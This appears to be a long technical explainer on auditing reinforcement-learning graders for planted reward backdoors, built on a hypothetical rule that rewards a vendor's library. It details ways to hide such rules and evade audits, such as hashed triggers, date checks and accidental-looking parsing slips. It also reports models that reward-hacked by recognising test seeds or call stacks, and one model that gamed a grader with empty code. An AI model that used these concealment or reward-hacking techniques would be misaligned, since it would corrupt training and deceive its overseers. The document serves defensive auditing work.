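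The last step is to delete the branch and rescore old rollouts, which takes minutes if the developer kept the test results. Suppose 600 of the 80,000 verdicts change. With the Halden rule, all 600 change from 1 to 0, occur in tasks that mention Halden, and involve answers that import the same library. Changes caused by genuine outages would cluster on the days the server was down. If no verdict changes, the branch could still be a plant whose trigger didn't come up in those rollouts, but the buyer loses nothing by leaving it out. The buyer can delete an unexplained branch without establishing whether anyone meant harm.

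### Where else can a rule hide?

The disguised version moved one word into a settings file. A supplier could hide it in many other places, and past backdoors in ordinary software give a good idea of which to search.

Imported packages are an obvious place to hide planted logic, because a reader tends to trust a function called `run_tests` without opening it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) recounts the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression library used by thousands of projects. The attackers' code took effect only when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, used the library. People noticed it because of odd performance. Similarly, a package could work normally for its other users and misbehave only inside a grader.

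Environment variables and dates are useful to an attacker who expects an inspection. A variable that exists on the training cluster but not on the auditor's laptop could switch the rule on only during training. Samhi and Bartel's standard example of a logic bomb activates 14 days after installation, by which time many acceptance tests would be over. A network call is worse, because it gives the supplier as much control over the reward as a hosted grader would.

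Code can also detect an audit from random seeds or the call stack (the list of functions a program is currently running). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports model-written answers that used these signals. One recognised a test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Another searched the call stack for the names of two test functions and skipped the real fix only when running inside them. These were models exploiting weak tests, with no supplier involved, but someone writing a grader could use the same methods to recognise particular tasks.

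Encoded constants need a different approach. A grader might contain 200 long strings of letters and digits, each a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of one task's text. A reader can't tell from the strings what the tasks have in common, but the buyer can hash all 10,000 of its tasks, find the 200 that match, and see that they all mention Halden.

The tests probably offer the most room to hide planted logic. The shared scoring function is a few dozen lines and the buyer reads it once, but 10,000 tasks may come with 10,000 test files, any of which could pass an answer for the wrong reason. Reading the grader can't reveal an attack made through the task texts or the simulator.

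A buyer who has already checked one delivery can compare the next one with it and only has to explain the changes. The buyer should also build the grader from the source it has read and compare the result with the package it received, because the two may not match. In the attacks on the file-transfer programs ProFTPD in 2010 and vsFTPd in 2011, intruders tampered with the release packages on the distribution servers.

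Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily for this kind of comparison, although it runs the two versions instead of reading them. In ten-minute trials on 13 open-source projects, it caught 90% of backdoored code changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. It also narrowed the manual review to under a dozen lines, even for releases that changed millions of lines. These results probably don't carry over to planted rewards. Lily flags unusual requests to the operating system, such as starting another program, on the assumption that any meaningful backdoor has to make them. The Halden rule returns 1 where it should return 0, which requires no such request. Comparing versions also can't find a rule that was there from the first delivery.

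### How often do reviewers notice planted code?

No available test had reviewers look for a reward rule hidden in a grader. The nearest evidence concerns deliberately planted security holes. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 150 real bug reports in five ways, adding a requirement that would lead a repair agent to introduce a hole such as an unsafe command or a weak hash. Agents running on three models then tried to fix the bugs. Depending on the model, 48.5% to 54.0% of the patches both passed the project's tests and contained the hole.

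The team then tested two static-analysis tools and four language models acting as judges on the patches. The tools, Bandit and Semgrep, search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. The judges received each patch along with the tools' findings. On average, the judges were right 55.4% of the time, which Trad and colleagues call slightly better than a coin toss.

That comparison overstates how well the judges did. Between 75% and 82% of the patches contained the planted hole, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored about 78%. Accuracy also combines missed plants and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a buyer. The last two columns below give rough estimates of each, calculated from accuracy and F1, another score the team reports.

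| Reviewer | Accuracy | Plants caught (estimate) | Clean patches flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 29.3% | 12% | 9% |
| Semgrep | 49.5% | 37% | 8% |
| Model judges, average | 55.4% | 46% | 13% |
| Model judges also shown the bug report, average | 65.9% | 59% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, also shown the bug report | 75.8% | 72% | 12% |

Trad and colleagues directly report catch rates of 10.4% to 13.2% for Bandit and 31.6% to 39.6% for Semgrep on patches that passed the tests. The estimates for the two tools agree with these rates.

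The judges did better when they could compare the code with the request behind it, which is a good reason to give a reviewer the task description and the contract along with the grader. When the judges screened the bug reports themselves, their accuracy rose from 44.5% to 62.3% once the prompt listed what to look for. Many of the remaining misses, 359 cases, occurred because a judge took the planted code for part of an ordinary fix or feature. The outage comment in the Halden grader encourages the same mistake.

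All these rates depend on how well the author hid the planted logic. On an older, cruder set of attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.1% of the time with the same information. A supplier has months to improve the concealment and can test it against the same commercial models the buyer will use.

A buyer with 10,000 test files would spend most of the work on false alarms. If 200 files are bad and a reviewer performs like the average judge without the bug report, it flags about 92 bad files and 1,270 good ones, so roughly one alarm in fifteen is real. That is still manageable, because the first real find shows what the planted code looks like, and a text search can then turn up the rest. It is more worrying if one person wrote all 200 in the same style, because a judge that dismisses the first as harmless may dismiss the rest too. If the planted rule is in the shared scoring function, the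 reviewer has only one chance to catch it.

The standard rules of static tools such as Bandit or Semgrep are unlikely to flag the Halden branch, because it runs no commands and opens no suspicious files. A static tool that looks for triggers in general will find it, but will also flag many innocent conditions. Samhi and Bartel ran such a tool on 508,122 Android apps and finished the analysis on about 80% of them. The tool falsely flagged at least 17% of the analysed apps. To reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.3%, they had to drop more than 90% of the sensitive operations from the watch list, and the tool then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps.

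Planted logic should be easier to find in graders than in phone apps. In apps, 98% of the triggers the tool found had to do with time, but an app can have many good reasons to check the date. A grader that is supposed to give a reward of 1 for passing tests has almost no reason to check it. The buyer can therefore write a Semgrep rule that flags every reward that depends on anything except the test results, and then read each match.

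It is less clear how good people are at this, because there seems to be no published measurement of how often a careful reader finds a planted rule in a grader, or even a planted vulnerability in code of similar length. Kokkonis and colleagues credit both luck and manual review with stopping the known attacks on major open-source projects. People do work quickly once something shows them where to look. When Samhi and Bartel checked 200 apps by hand using their tool's output, they could locate the malicious code in under two minutes on average.

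*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that favours replacing human reviewers with AI agents, concedes that an unsure person will usually say so, while a model may silently approve the code. It proposes using several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, and requiring them all to agree. If three reviewers each had a 54% chance of missing a plant and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 16% of the time. Their blind spots probably overlap, so the real figure would be higher. The paper also warns that submitted code can contain instructions aimed at a reviewing model. A buyer can give one reviewer the grader with its comments removed and another the full version, then investigate any disagreement.

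A reviewer can reject a grader without finding the planted rule. Chen and colleagues tested their reviewer and CodeRabbit, a commercial one, on 14 code changes that lacked a necessary security check. The team created these flaws by undoing real security fixes or leaving them incomplete, so most began as accidents. Each reviewer blocked 9 of the 14 changes, but Chen's identified the missing check three times as often. If a reviewer rejects a grader for an unrelated bug, the supplier can fix that bug and deliver the grader again with the planted rule still in it. The buyer should therefore ask each reviewer for the exact condition under which the grader rewards a failed answer.

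The buyer should also run any proposed repair. Rajan asked a language model whether new tests would block known wrong answers in coding environments with accidental defects. Even after tests that rejected the correct solution were discarded, 16 of the 42 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the code were wrong (38%).

### Code that is too complex, and code that looks like a mistake

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any automatic inspection can do. No method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For any program M, someone could write a grader that pays 1 if the tests pass, and otherwise runs M to the end and then applies the Halden rule. This grader pays failed answers only if M eventually stops. A tool that could always tell whether a grader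 pays failed answers could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A buyer can avoid having to judge every possible program, however, by refusing any grader that the supplier can't explain. The contract might require that one short function compute the reward from a list of test results, with no other inputs, no network access, and no code loaded while it runs. That function would be simple enough to check completely. The program that runs the tests can't be so simple, because it has to execute whatever the model wrote, but it can report its results in a fixed format and affect the reward in no other way.

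Samhi and Bartel found that the time their analysis tool needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of objects and branches in an app, so an author could pad a program until the inspection ran out of time. A buyer can apply the same policy here and treat an unfinished inspection as a failed one.

Even a short, readable program can hide malicious behavior. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, invited programmers to write such programs in the C language and make the malicious part look like an honest mistake if anyone found it. The 2015 task resembled writing a grader. Entrants wrote a function for nuclear disarmament inspections that compared a warhead's radiation readings with a reference and returned yes or no, and it had to accept a fake under some hidden circumstance. Linus Åkesson won with two files that used the same name for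 number types of different precision, so one file misread the other's data. The program has no suspicious branch, and many C programmers have made the same mistake by accident.

A Halden grader could use a similar slip:

```
failures = first_number_before("failed", test_output)
return 1 if failures == 0 else 0
```

When three tests fail, the test program prints "3 failed" at the end, and the grader reads the first number it finds before the word "failed". If Halden's library prints "0 failed connections" whenever it loads, the grader finds that 0 first and rewards the answer. The grader's code contains no vendor list and doesn't check the task text, so a programmer could have written it by mistake.

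A reader who looks only for strange conditions will miss this version, but the list of inputs still reveals it. The test output contains whatever the answer prints, so the answer can influence its own reward without passing a test. Taking the results from the test program's structured report fixes this, because printed messages can't interfere there. The contest also shows why a buyer shouldn't clear a defect just because it looks accidental.

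### Graders without readable source

Compiled code can be read, but it lacks the names and structure that help a reader. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted backdoors in compiled open-source network programs and gave AI agents the usual reverse-engineering tools. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Across models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists a GPT-5.2 coding model that found 46% and raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so few clean programs were tested. Models released since February 2026 may do better, as the top score rose from 21% to 49% in the year before.

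One of the failures shows why it helps to trace inputs. Grabowski and colleagues had added seven lines to a network program so that it would run any command sent to it in a made-up message field. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and saw that it executed the command, but decided that this was a normal feature of the program without checking where the command came from.

A grader that is itself a neural network has no branches to read. Its program multiplies the input by billions of stored numbers, and a planted preference would be somewhere in those numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide one so well that no practical inspection will find it. Their models are classifiers that give one of two answers, +1 or −1, such as a bank's decision on a loan. The trainer delivers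 a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input *x* slightly to get an input *x′* for which

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier. The proven result depends on how much the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any model. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The trainer alters an input so that it carries a valid signature, which makes the model reverse its answer. Without the key, an inspector can't find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. It doesn't guarantee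 that the backdoor stays hidden from a buyer who examines the model's internals.

The proofs cover much less when the buyer has all the parameters and the training data. One applies to random Fourier features, an older technique that fits a simple model on top of random transformations of the input. The other applies to random networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to problems used in modern cryptography. Models this small are not a concern for someone buying a grader. The proofs do not establish that a plant can be undetectable in a large language model whose parameters the buyer holds, and they do not provide a way to find one.

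A planted reward is also harder to hide than a backdoor in a loan model. The backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues requires altered inputs to be vanishingly rare in normal use, and a corrupt bank customer can wait years before using one. But a planted reward has to be given repeatedly during training for the model to learn from it. The model can't forge a signature, so the supplier would have to put the signatures in the task texts, and the buyer's own tasks would then include the inputs that trigger the false rewards. The buyer could find those rewards by checking the answers some other way, without understanding the grader.

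Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how a buyer might neutralise a backdoor it can't find. Further training doesn't reliably work, because an attacker can make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. A trainer could also prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose, though this suits a supplier that only provides computing power, not one hired for its expertise. A buyer of graders can more simply read the supplier's rubric and apply it with its own model.

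If the grader stays on the supplier's servers, reading its source code doesn't help much, because the buyer can't confirm that the servers run the same code. The buyer can insist on a copy of the grader, or send the service prepared answers and study the scores.

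## What can be found by running the grader on prepared inputs?

A buyer can also test a grader by giving it answers whose correct score is already known. Several of these tests require only a score from the supplier, so they work on compiled code and even on graders the buyer can't open. The disguised Halden grader, which rewards failed answers that import Halden's library when the task names Halden, is a good test case.

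### Changing a detail that should not matter

In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program on two inputs that differ only in a way that shouldn't affect the result, and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right result, only that it should be the same for both inputs. When testing a grader, a company's name is an obvious detail to change in the input.

Suppose the buyer takes a Halden task and submits an answer that imports Halden's library and does nothing else. It then submits one that imports a different library, and repeats both on a copy of the task in which an invented firm, Norvik, replaces Halden. The grader returns these rewards:

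| | Answer imports Halden's library | Answer imports another library |
|---|---|---|
| Task names Halden | 1 | 0 |
| Task names Norvik | 0 | 0 |

All four answers fail the tests, so a grader without the planted rule would give four zeros. If the answers were correct, all four would get a reward of 1 and the rule would stay hidden. Changing only the firm's name would also fail to reveal the rule if the answer used another library. Correct answers are still worth testing, because they can expose a grader that gives a slightly higher reward to correct code that uses Halden's library.

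A script can swap every company, product and library name in turn and list the pairs whose rewards differ, so the buyer doesn't have to suspect Halden in advance.

That list will also contain ordinary bugs. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four graders for maths answers with 43 kinds of rewrite and collected 307,420 verdicts. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that left a correct answer mathematically unchanged. In one grader, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. A buyer looking for the Halden rule can set most wrongful rejections aside, because that rule rewards wrong answers.

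An accidental bug in another of the four graders behaved much like a planted rule. When Xin submitted answers that were off by one, that grader rejected all of them if the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. The grader allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. The average acceptance rate was 16%, which doesn't show that there was a threshold.

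An average would also hide the Halden rule. If the buyer submits a useless answer that uses Halden's library to each of the 10,000 tasks, the grader rewards 2% of them, which could pass for the ordinary errors of a lenient grader. If the buyer groups the results by the company in the task, the rate is 100% for Halden and zero for every other company.

### Damaging a correct answer

In mutation testing, the tester introduces errors into the reference solution and checks that each damaged version, or mutant, loses the reward. The share of mutants that a test suite catches is its mutation score, and *Ockhamareto* (2026) cites evidence that suites with high scores also find more real faults.

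Ordinary test suites miss many mutants (wrong variants of a correct solution) even when nobody has planted anything. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, the original tests caught 61% of 1,688 mutants, and an enlarged set caught 96%. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the first usable versions of new test suites missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, or 20.7%.

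At that rate, a buyer who submitted one mutant for each of the 9,800 ordinary tasks would see about 2,030 rewarded by accident. The planted rule would add at most 200, and only where the mutant still imported Halden's library. Accidental and planted rewards are easier to tell apart if the buyer submits answers that contain only the line importing the library. Any serious test suite should fail such answers, so few will be rewarded by accident, but the planted rule would reward all 200.

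Mutation also works on graders that score data instead of code. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders still rewarded outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table whose other results had been replaced by "not a number". A language model that made one-shot attempts to cheat these graders had found none of the five faults. This is probably because it was looking for shortcuts, while mutation systematically alters fields that the grader may never check.

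Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to sequences of actions in *Gaia2*, a set of tasks from Meta in which a model uses simulated phone apps to do things such as send messages and book cabs. The grader checks every action that changes something against a known correct sequence. Ordinary code checks exact fields, such as which email the model replied to, and a language model judges free text. To test the grader, the team altered the correct sequences in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then compared its verdicts with the expected ones. Under the grader's rules, swapping two independent actions should make no difference, while replying to the wrong email should lose the reward.

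Froger and colleagues warn that these checks "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what a model really does, so they also compared the grader with human labels on 450 real attempts. The grader agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model judging the whole attempt by itself agreed with 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

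The team then used the grader as a reward in training, and the model being trained learned to cheat an early version. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts. The model filled this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the judging model accepted it. An extra check on the message's style stopped the cheating.

This fault was accidental, but a buyer looking for planted rules also struggles to know which alterations to try. Testing the grader throughout training on fresh attempts from the model helps. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), points out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. It cites one grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

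### How quickly can generated answers find a fault?

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and checking for behavior that should not happen, which for a grader is rewarding a wrong answer. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built three small graders with deliberate bugs, along with a strict version of each.

The maths grader took the first number in the text as the answer, didn't require a marked final answer, ignored contradictions and accepted nearby values. The tool-call grader checked structured requests for a program to do something, such as schedule an event. It confirmed that the required fields existed but did not catch wrong values, wrong tool names, extra fields or duplicates. The code grader ran only the tests the model could see, accepted printed text as proof of a correct result and had no time limit. Ray generated wrong answers to match these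 flaws and gave each one to both versions of the grader, in ten runs with different random seeds.

| Grader | Wrong answers per run | Paid by the buggy version | Paid by the strict version | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 83.2% | 0% | Requiring a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% | Checking the values in the request |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% | Ignoring printed text |

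Ray next kept the answers that only the buggy version rewarded and altered them further. After one round, every answer in the new batch exploited a bug. Two automatic search methods that used only the reward did almost as well on maths and tool calls. One kept and altered high-scoring templates, and the other was a very simple form of reinforcement learning. Both reached average rewards of 0.97 or more, while the strict versions accepted only 15% to 18% of their answers.

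In a further test, Ray counted how many queries a search needed to find a first exploit. Two were enough in 94 of 100 trials on maths and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. The search found no exploits in the strict versions.

Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers. Math-verify, a widely used maths grader, rewarded 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number in the text without marking it as the final answer, so Ray treats them as a mismatch with a stricter standard. A checker based on the algebra program SymPy rewarded none of the 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers, though it could parse only 76 of the 100, against 90 for math-verify. The third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A buyer should count crashes and unreadable inputs separately, because otherwise a grader that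 fails on every test will look perfectly strict. In a final test of 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong, the buggy code grader rewarded all 16 wrong programs and the strict one rewarded none of them.

A buyer can't use these results to estimate how quickly fuzzing would find a planted rule. Ray inserted the bugs on purpose, but they imitate common mistakes, and the generated answers were aimed at them. The bugs were also very broad, while a planted rule can be far narrower. If a grader rewards 86.9% of wrong answers, two wrong answers picked at random will include a rewarded one 98% of the time (1 − 0.131² ≈ 0.98), so very little searching was needed.

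### The odds of hitting a trigger

If a trigger is present in a fraction *p* of possible inputs, *n* independent random tests hit it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The name Halden appears in 2% of the tasks, so the buyer needs 149 tests for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that every test answer is wrong and imports Halden's library. If only one test answer in 20 imports it, the chance that a test meets all these conditions falls to 0.1% and the buyer needs 2,995 tests, which a script can still run easily.

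A trigger that requires an exact string is hard to find with random tests. There are 26⁸, or about 2 × 10¹¹, strings of eight letters. A 95% chance of hitting a particular one takes about 6 × 10¹¹ random tests, which would take about 20 years at a thousand tests a second.

A planted trigger can only work if it comes up in training, so it must appear either in the delivered tasks or in answers the model already gives sometimes. Those tasks and the model's earlier attempts are therefore the best test inputs, and much better than random text.

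Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that supports this. The team deliberately put errors into a grader for arithmetic tasks and trained models with it. With a correct grader, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger and how much reward it earned. A trigger that earned the reward only half the time did not cause such damage.

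This is closer to a planted rule than Ray's bugs are, and it partly makes up for the missing experiment on hidden conditions in a language model's grader. But the triggers were words in the answer, whereas the Halden rule also depends on the task and teaches a habit that appears only on certain tasks.

### Fuzzers that learn from the program

AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer, records which branches of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new branches, and alters those further. It can split a comparison with an eight-letter string into eight single-letter comparisons. Each correct letter then reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer can find the string one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 2 × 10¹¹.

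The best evidence on deliberately planted rules comes from ordinary software. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) combines the fuzzer AFL++ with a form of paired testing. For each new input, the tool finds an earlier one that took a similar path through the program, and raises an alarm if the two lead to different kinds of request to the operating system. The team tested it on 17 backdoors, of which seven came from real attacks and router manufacturers and ten were inserted by a researcher who had not worked on the tool.

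ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. In the other 24, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever the fuzzer did produce one, the comparison detected it. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per program, at roughly two minutes each.

Good starting inputs helped a great deal. ROSA missed one router backdoor in all ten runs that began with general web requests, but found it in seven of ten that began with bare requests for a web address, where such a trigger was likely to be. For the Halden grader, the equivalent is to start from real tasks and attempts.

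ROSA watches only requests to the operating system, so in its current form it would miss the Halden rule, as would Lily, the tool for comparing versions. To catch the rule, a buyer would have to compare rewards and treat any two answers with the same test results but different rewards as an alarm. No one seems to have published a trial of this. Speed is also a problem, because a fuzzer may need millions of runs and a coding task's tests can take minutes. The buyer could replace `run_tests` with a stand-in that always reports failure, which would make the scoring code fast to fuzz but leave the test files unexamined.

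### Code that no test has reached

Branch coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. A coverage tool marks each branch that runs, and the unmarked branches have not been tested.

On the disguised Halden grader, the buyer might first submit all 10,000 reference solutions. They pass, so the grader returns 1 before it reaches the loop over unreliable vendors. The buyer then submits 10,000 empty answers. These enter the loop, but none of them imports Halden's library, so the only line that has still not run is the `return 1` inside the loop, which is the planted rule. The buyer can read that line and ask what it is for without having guessed the name Halden.

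Full coverage doesn't prove that a grader is sound. If the settings file listed five vendors, a test that triggered the exception for one would count the line as covered, and the other four could go unnoticed. The version of the grader that misreads "0 failed connections" has no hidden branch, because both its lines run every time. Submitting the answer that only imports Halden's library exposes that version, because loading the library prints the misleading message.

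Symbolic execution can find an input that reaches a given line of code. It treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along the path to the line, and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. For the Halden line, it can construct a failing answer that imports Halden's library in a task that names Halden. If a condition requires an eight-letter string, the solver can copy the string from the condition.

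A solver cannot find the trigger if the grader checks for it with a one-way function. For example, the grader could hash the task text and compare the result with a stored value. To construct a matching text, the solver would have to invert the hash, which hash functions are designed to prevent. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) tested three tools on small programs, each with a branch hidden behind one kind of difficulty. The best tool, Angr, reached about a third of the branches, and none of the three reached a branch behind a cryptographic function. The tools are old, but better ones would still have to invert the hash. Similarly, Kokkonis and colleagues left the XZ Utils backdoor out of their tests because only someone with the attackers' private key can trigger it.

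A coverage report can reveal a planted condition even if the buyer can't find the input that satisfies it. The line after the hash comparison is listed as unreached until a test runs it, and the buyer can read that line and see that it gives a reward. There are few legitimate reasons for a grader to compare against a hash. The supplier might have hashed an answer so that a model can't read the solution from a file, but then the supplier can give the buyer the plain answer. If the supplier can't explain the comparison, the buyer should reject the grader without trying to find the input that satisfies it.

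### Hosted graders, neural graders and graders that recognise a test

The tests differ in how much access they need.

| Test | Sealed container | Grader on the supplier's servers | Neural grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many repeats |
| Mutation of reference solutions | Yes | Yes, if the service accepts the buyer's own answers | Yes |
| Random fuzzing | Yes | Yes, but the supplier sees every query | Yes |
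| Guided fuzzing and branch coverage | Usually, since tools can monitor compiled code | No | No useful branches to follow |
| Symbolic execution | Sometimes | No | Not in practice for a large model |

A neural grader runs much the same calculations for every input, so coverage measurements are uninformative. The natural test is to compare scores on paired inputs, and two methods do this to find biases that arose by accident. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites an answer so that only surface features such as tone or formatting change, then measures how far the score moves and whether the grader now prefers a rival answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if the grader disagrees with human preferences and the bias passes a counterfactual test in both directions. For Halden, the counterfactual test would mean adding the library to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one.

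Detecting a small bias takes many test answers. If a neural grader accepts 50% of answers without Halden's library and 55% with it, the buyer needs about 1,600 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The buyer needs fewer if the answers are in closely matched pairs.

Accidental faults can also make a planted one hard to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" made one older judge, Llama-3-70B, accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. Random queries won't find the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, which is another reason to test the grader on the delivered tasks.

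All these tests fail if the grader can detect that it is being tested, for example from the date or a missing setting. The buyer can therefore run them on the training cluster, with the same settings as a training run and the clock moved forward.

A hosted grader is harder to test because the server could recognize an obvious test input, such as an answer containing only an import line. The buyer can instead send plausible wrong answers from old rollouts during a real training run and discard the rewards. The buyer can also resend attempts that the server scored during training and compare the scores. The server could be set up to store every attempt and return its earlier score, so the buyer should rename a variable or two before resending.

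## Can a second, independent grader expose a planted reward?

A model writes many thousands of answers in training, and for most of them the supplier's grader gives the only score. Unlike prepared test answers, these have no known correct score. A buyer can have a second grader score some of them and study the cases where the two graders disagree.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Developers log almost everything during a training run, but the log alone can't guarantee that they will find wrongly rewarded answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

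In their setting, R(x, y) is 1 if the grader rewards answer *y* to task *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, c(x, y) is 1 if the answer completes the task, and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that the grader stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct answer, so c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y). An accepted error is an answer with R = 1 and c = 0. The training record contains every task, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

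Imagine two training runs that start from the same model and use the same random numbers. In one, every rewarded answer is correct. In the other, some are wrong. Both runs draw the same first task, and the model writes the same answer. The grader gives the same reward, so the update is the same too, and this repeats at every later step. The two runs end with identical records. Proposition 4.1 puts this as

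$$\operatorname{Law}_{c=R}(L_t) = \operatorname{Law}_{c=c_1}(L_t)$$

where *L_t* is the record up to time *t*, "Law" means its probability distribution, and *c₁* is any assignment of right and wrong that fits the rewards but includes some accepted errors. An alarm that uses only the record will go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Proposition 4.2 applies when the developer knows that some rewarded answers are wrong and wants to identify them. For any method that uses only the record, and any rewarded answer, there is a possible assignment of right and wrong answers under which the method misjudges that answer at least half the time. Under Proposition 4.3, no correction to the training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers, because the record would look the same if the right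 and wrong answers were swapped.

A faster rise in the success rate on Halden tasks, for example, could also mean that Halden's library is simply good at solving them.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but some monitors may still work on some tasks. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of what a task requires can overcome this limit. For example, a programmer who knows from outside the record that importing a library can't repair a date calculation can immediately reject such an answer.

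The assumption about correct answers matters more to a buyer. Suppose the Halden grader never rewards a failed answer, but on the 200 Halden tasks it gives zero to correct answers that use any other library. Every rewarded answer is then correct, and training still pushes the model towards Halden's library. The three propositions don't cover this rule. Dropping the assumption doesn't help a monitor, because it only adds to the possible truths that fit the record. A buyer who sends only rewarded answers to the second grader will find nothing wrong, so the sample has to include rejected answers. Accidental rejections would make such a rule hard to notice. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard coding tasks, which found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

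A second grader that only marks answers as pass or fail will also miss a rule that gives correct answers slightly more reward for using Halden's library. To find such a rule, the buyer has to compare reward sizes among answers that both graders accept.

In one experiment, an audit corrected for a flawed grader without covering every answer. Moya and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and a hint in each task gave a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers to adjust the training updates, 95.2% were correct. However, the task was tiny, and the audit labels were never wrong, which no buyer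 can count on.

### What could serve as the second grader?

A buyer has five realistic choices.

| Second grader | What it adds | Its usual mistakes | How it can end up depending on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Cases that the supplier's tests omit | Rejects valid but unexpected solutions | The author derives the tests from the supplier's reference solution |
| Running the answer beside a reference solution | Any difference in behaviour on the chosen inputs | Flags harmless differences | The supplier wrote the reference solution |
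| Another supplier's grader | Different code and staff | Has bugs, and possibly plants, of its own | Both firms use the same contractors or resell the same tests |
| Language-model judge | An opinion on tasks that have no tests | Accepts wrong answers that look good | Both graders use the same model |
| Human expert | Doubts about the task itself | Gets tired, and can check only a few answers | The expert also works for the supplier |

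Rule-based graders and language model judges make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based grader wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A buyer who compares the two types of grader should therefore expect many disagreements even if nothing has been planted.

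A disagreement between graders also doesn't prove that the original one made an error. When researchers extended the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the new tests rejected some answers that the old ones had passed. On inspection, only about half of those answers were wrong.

Any of the five would probably expose the plain Halden rule, since a competent second grader should reject most answers that fail the supplier's own tests. A plant in the tests or the reference solution is harder to expose, because a second grader may use those too.

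### What independence requires

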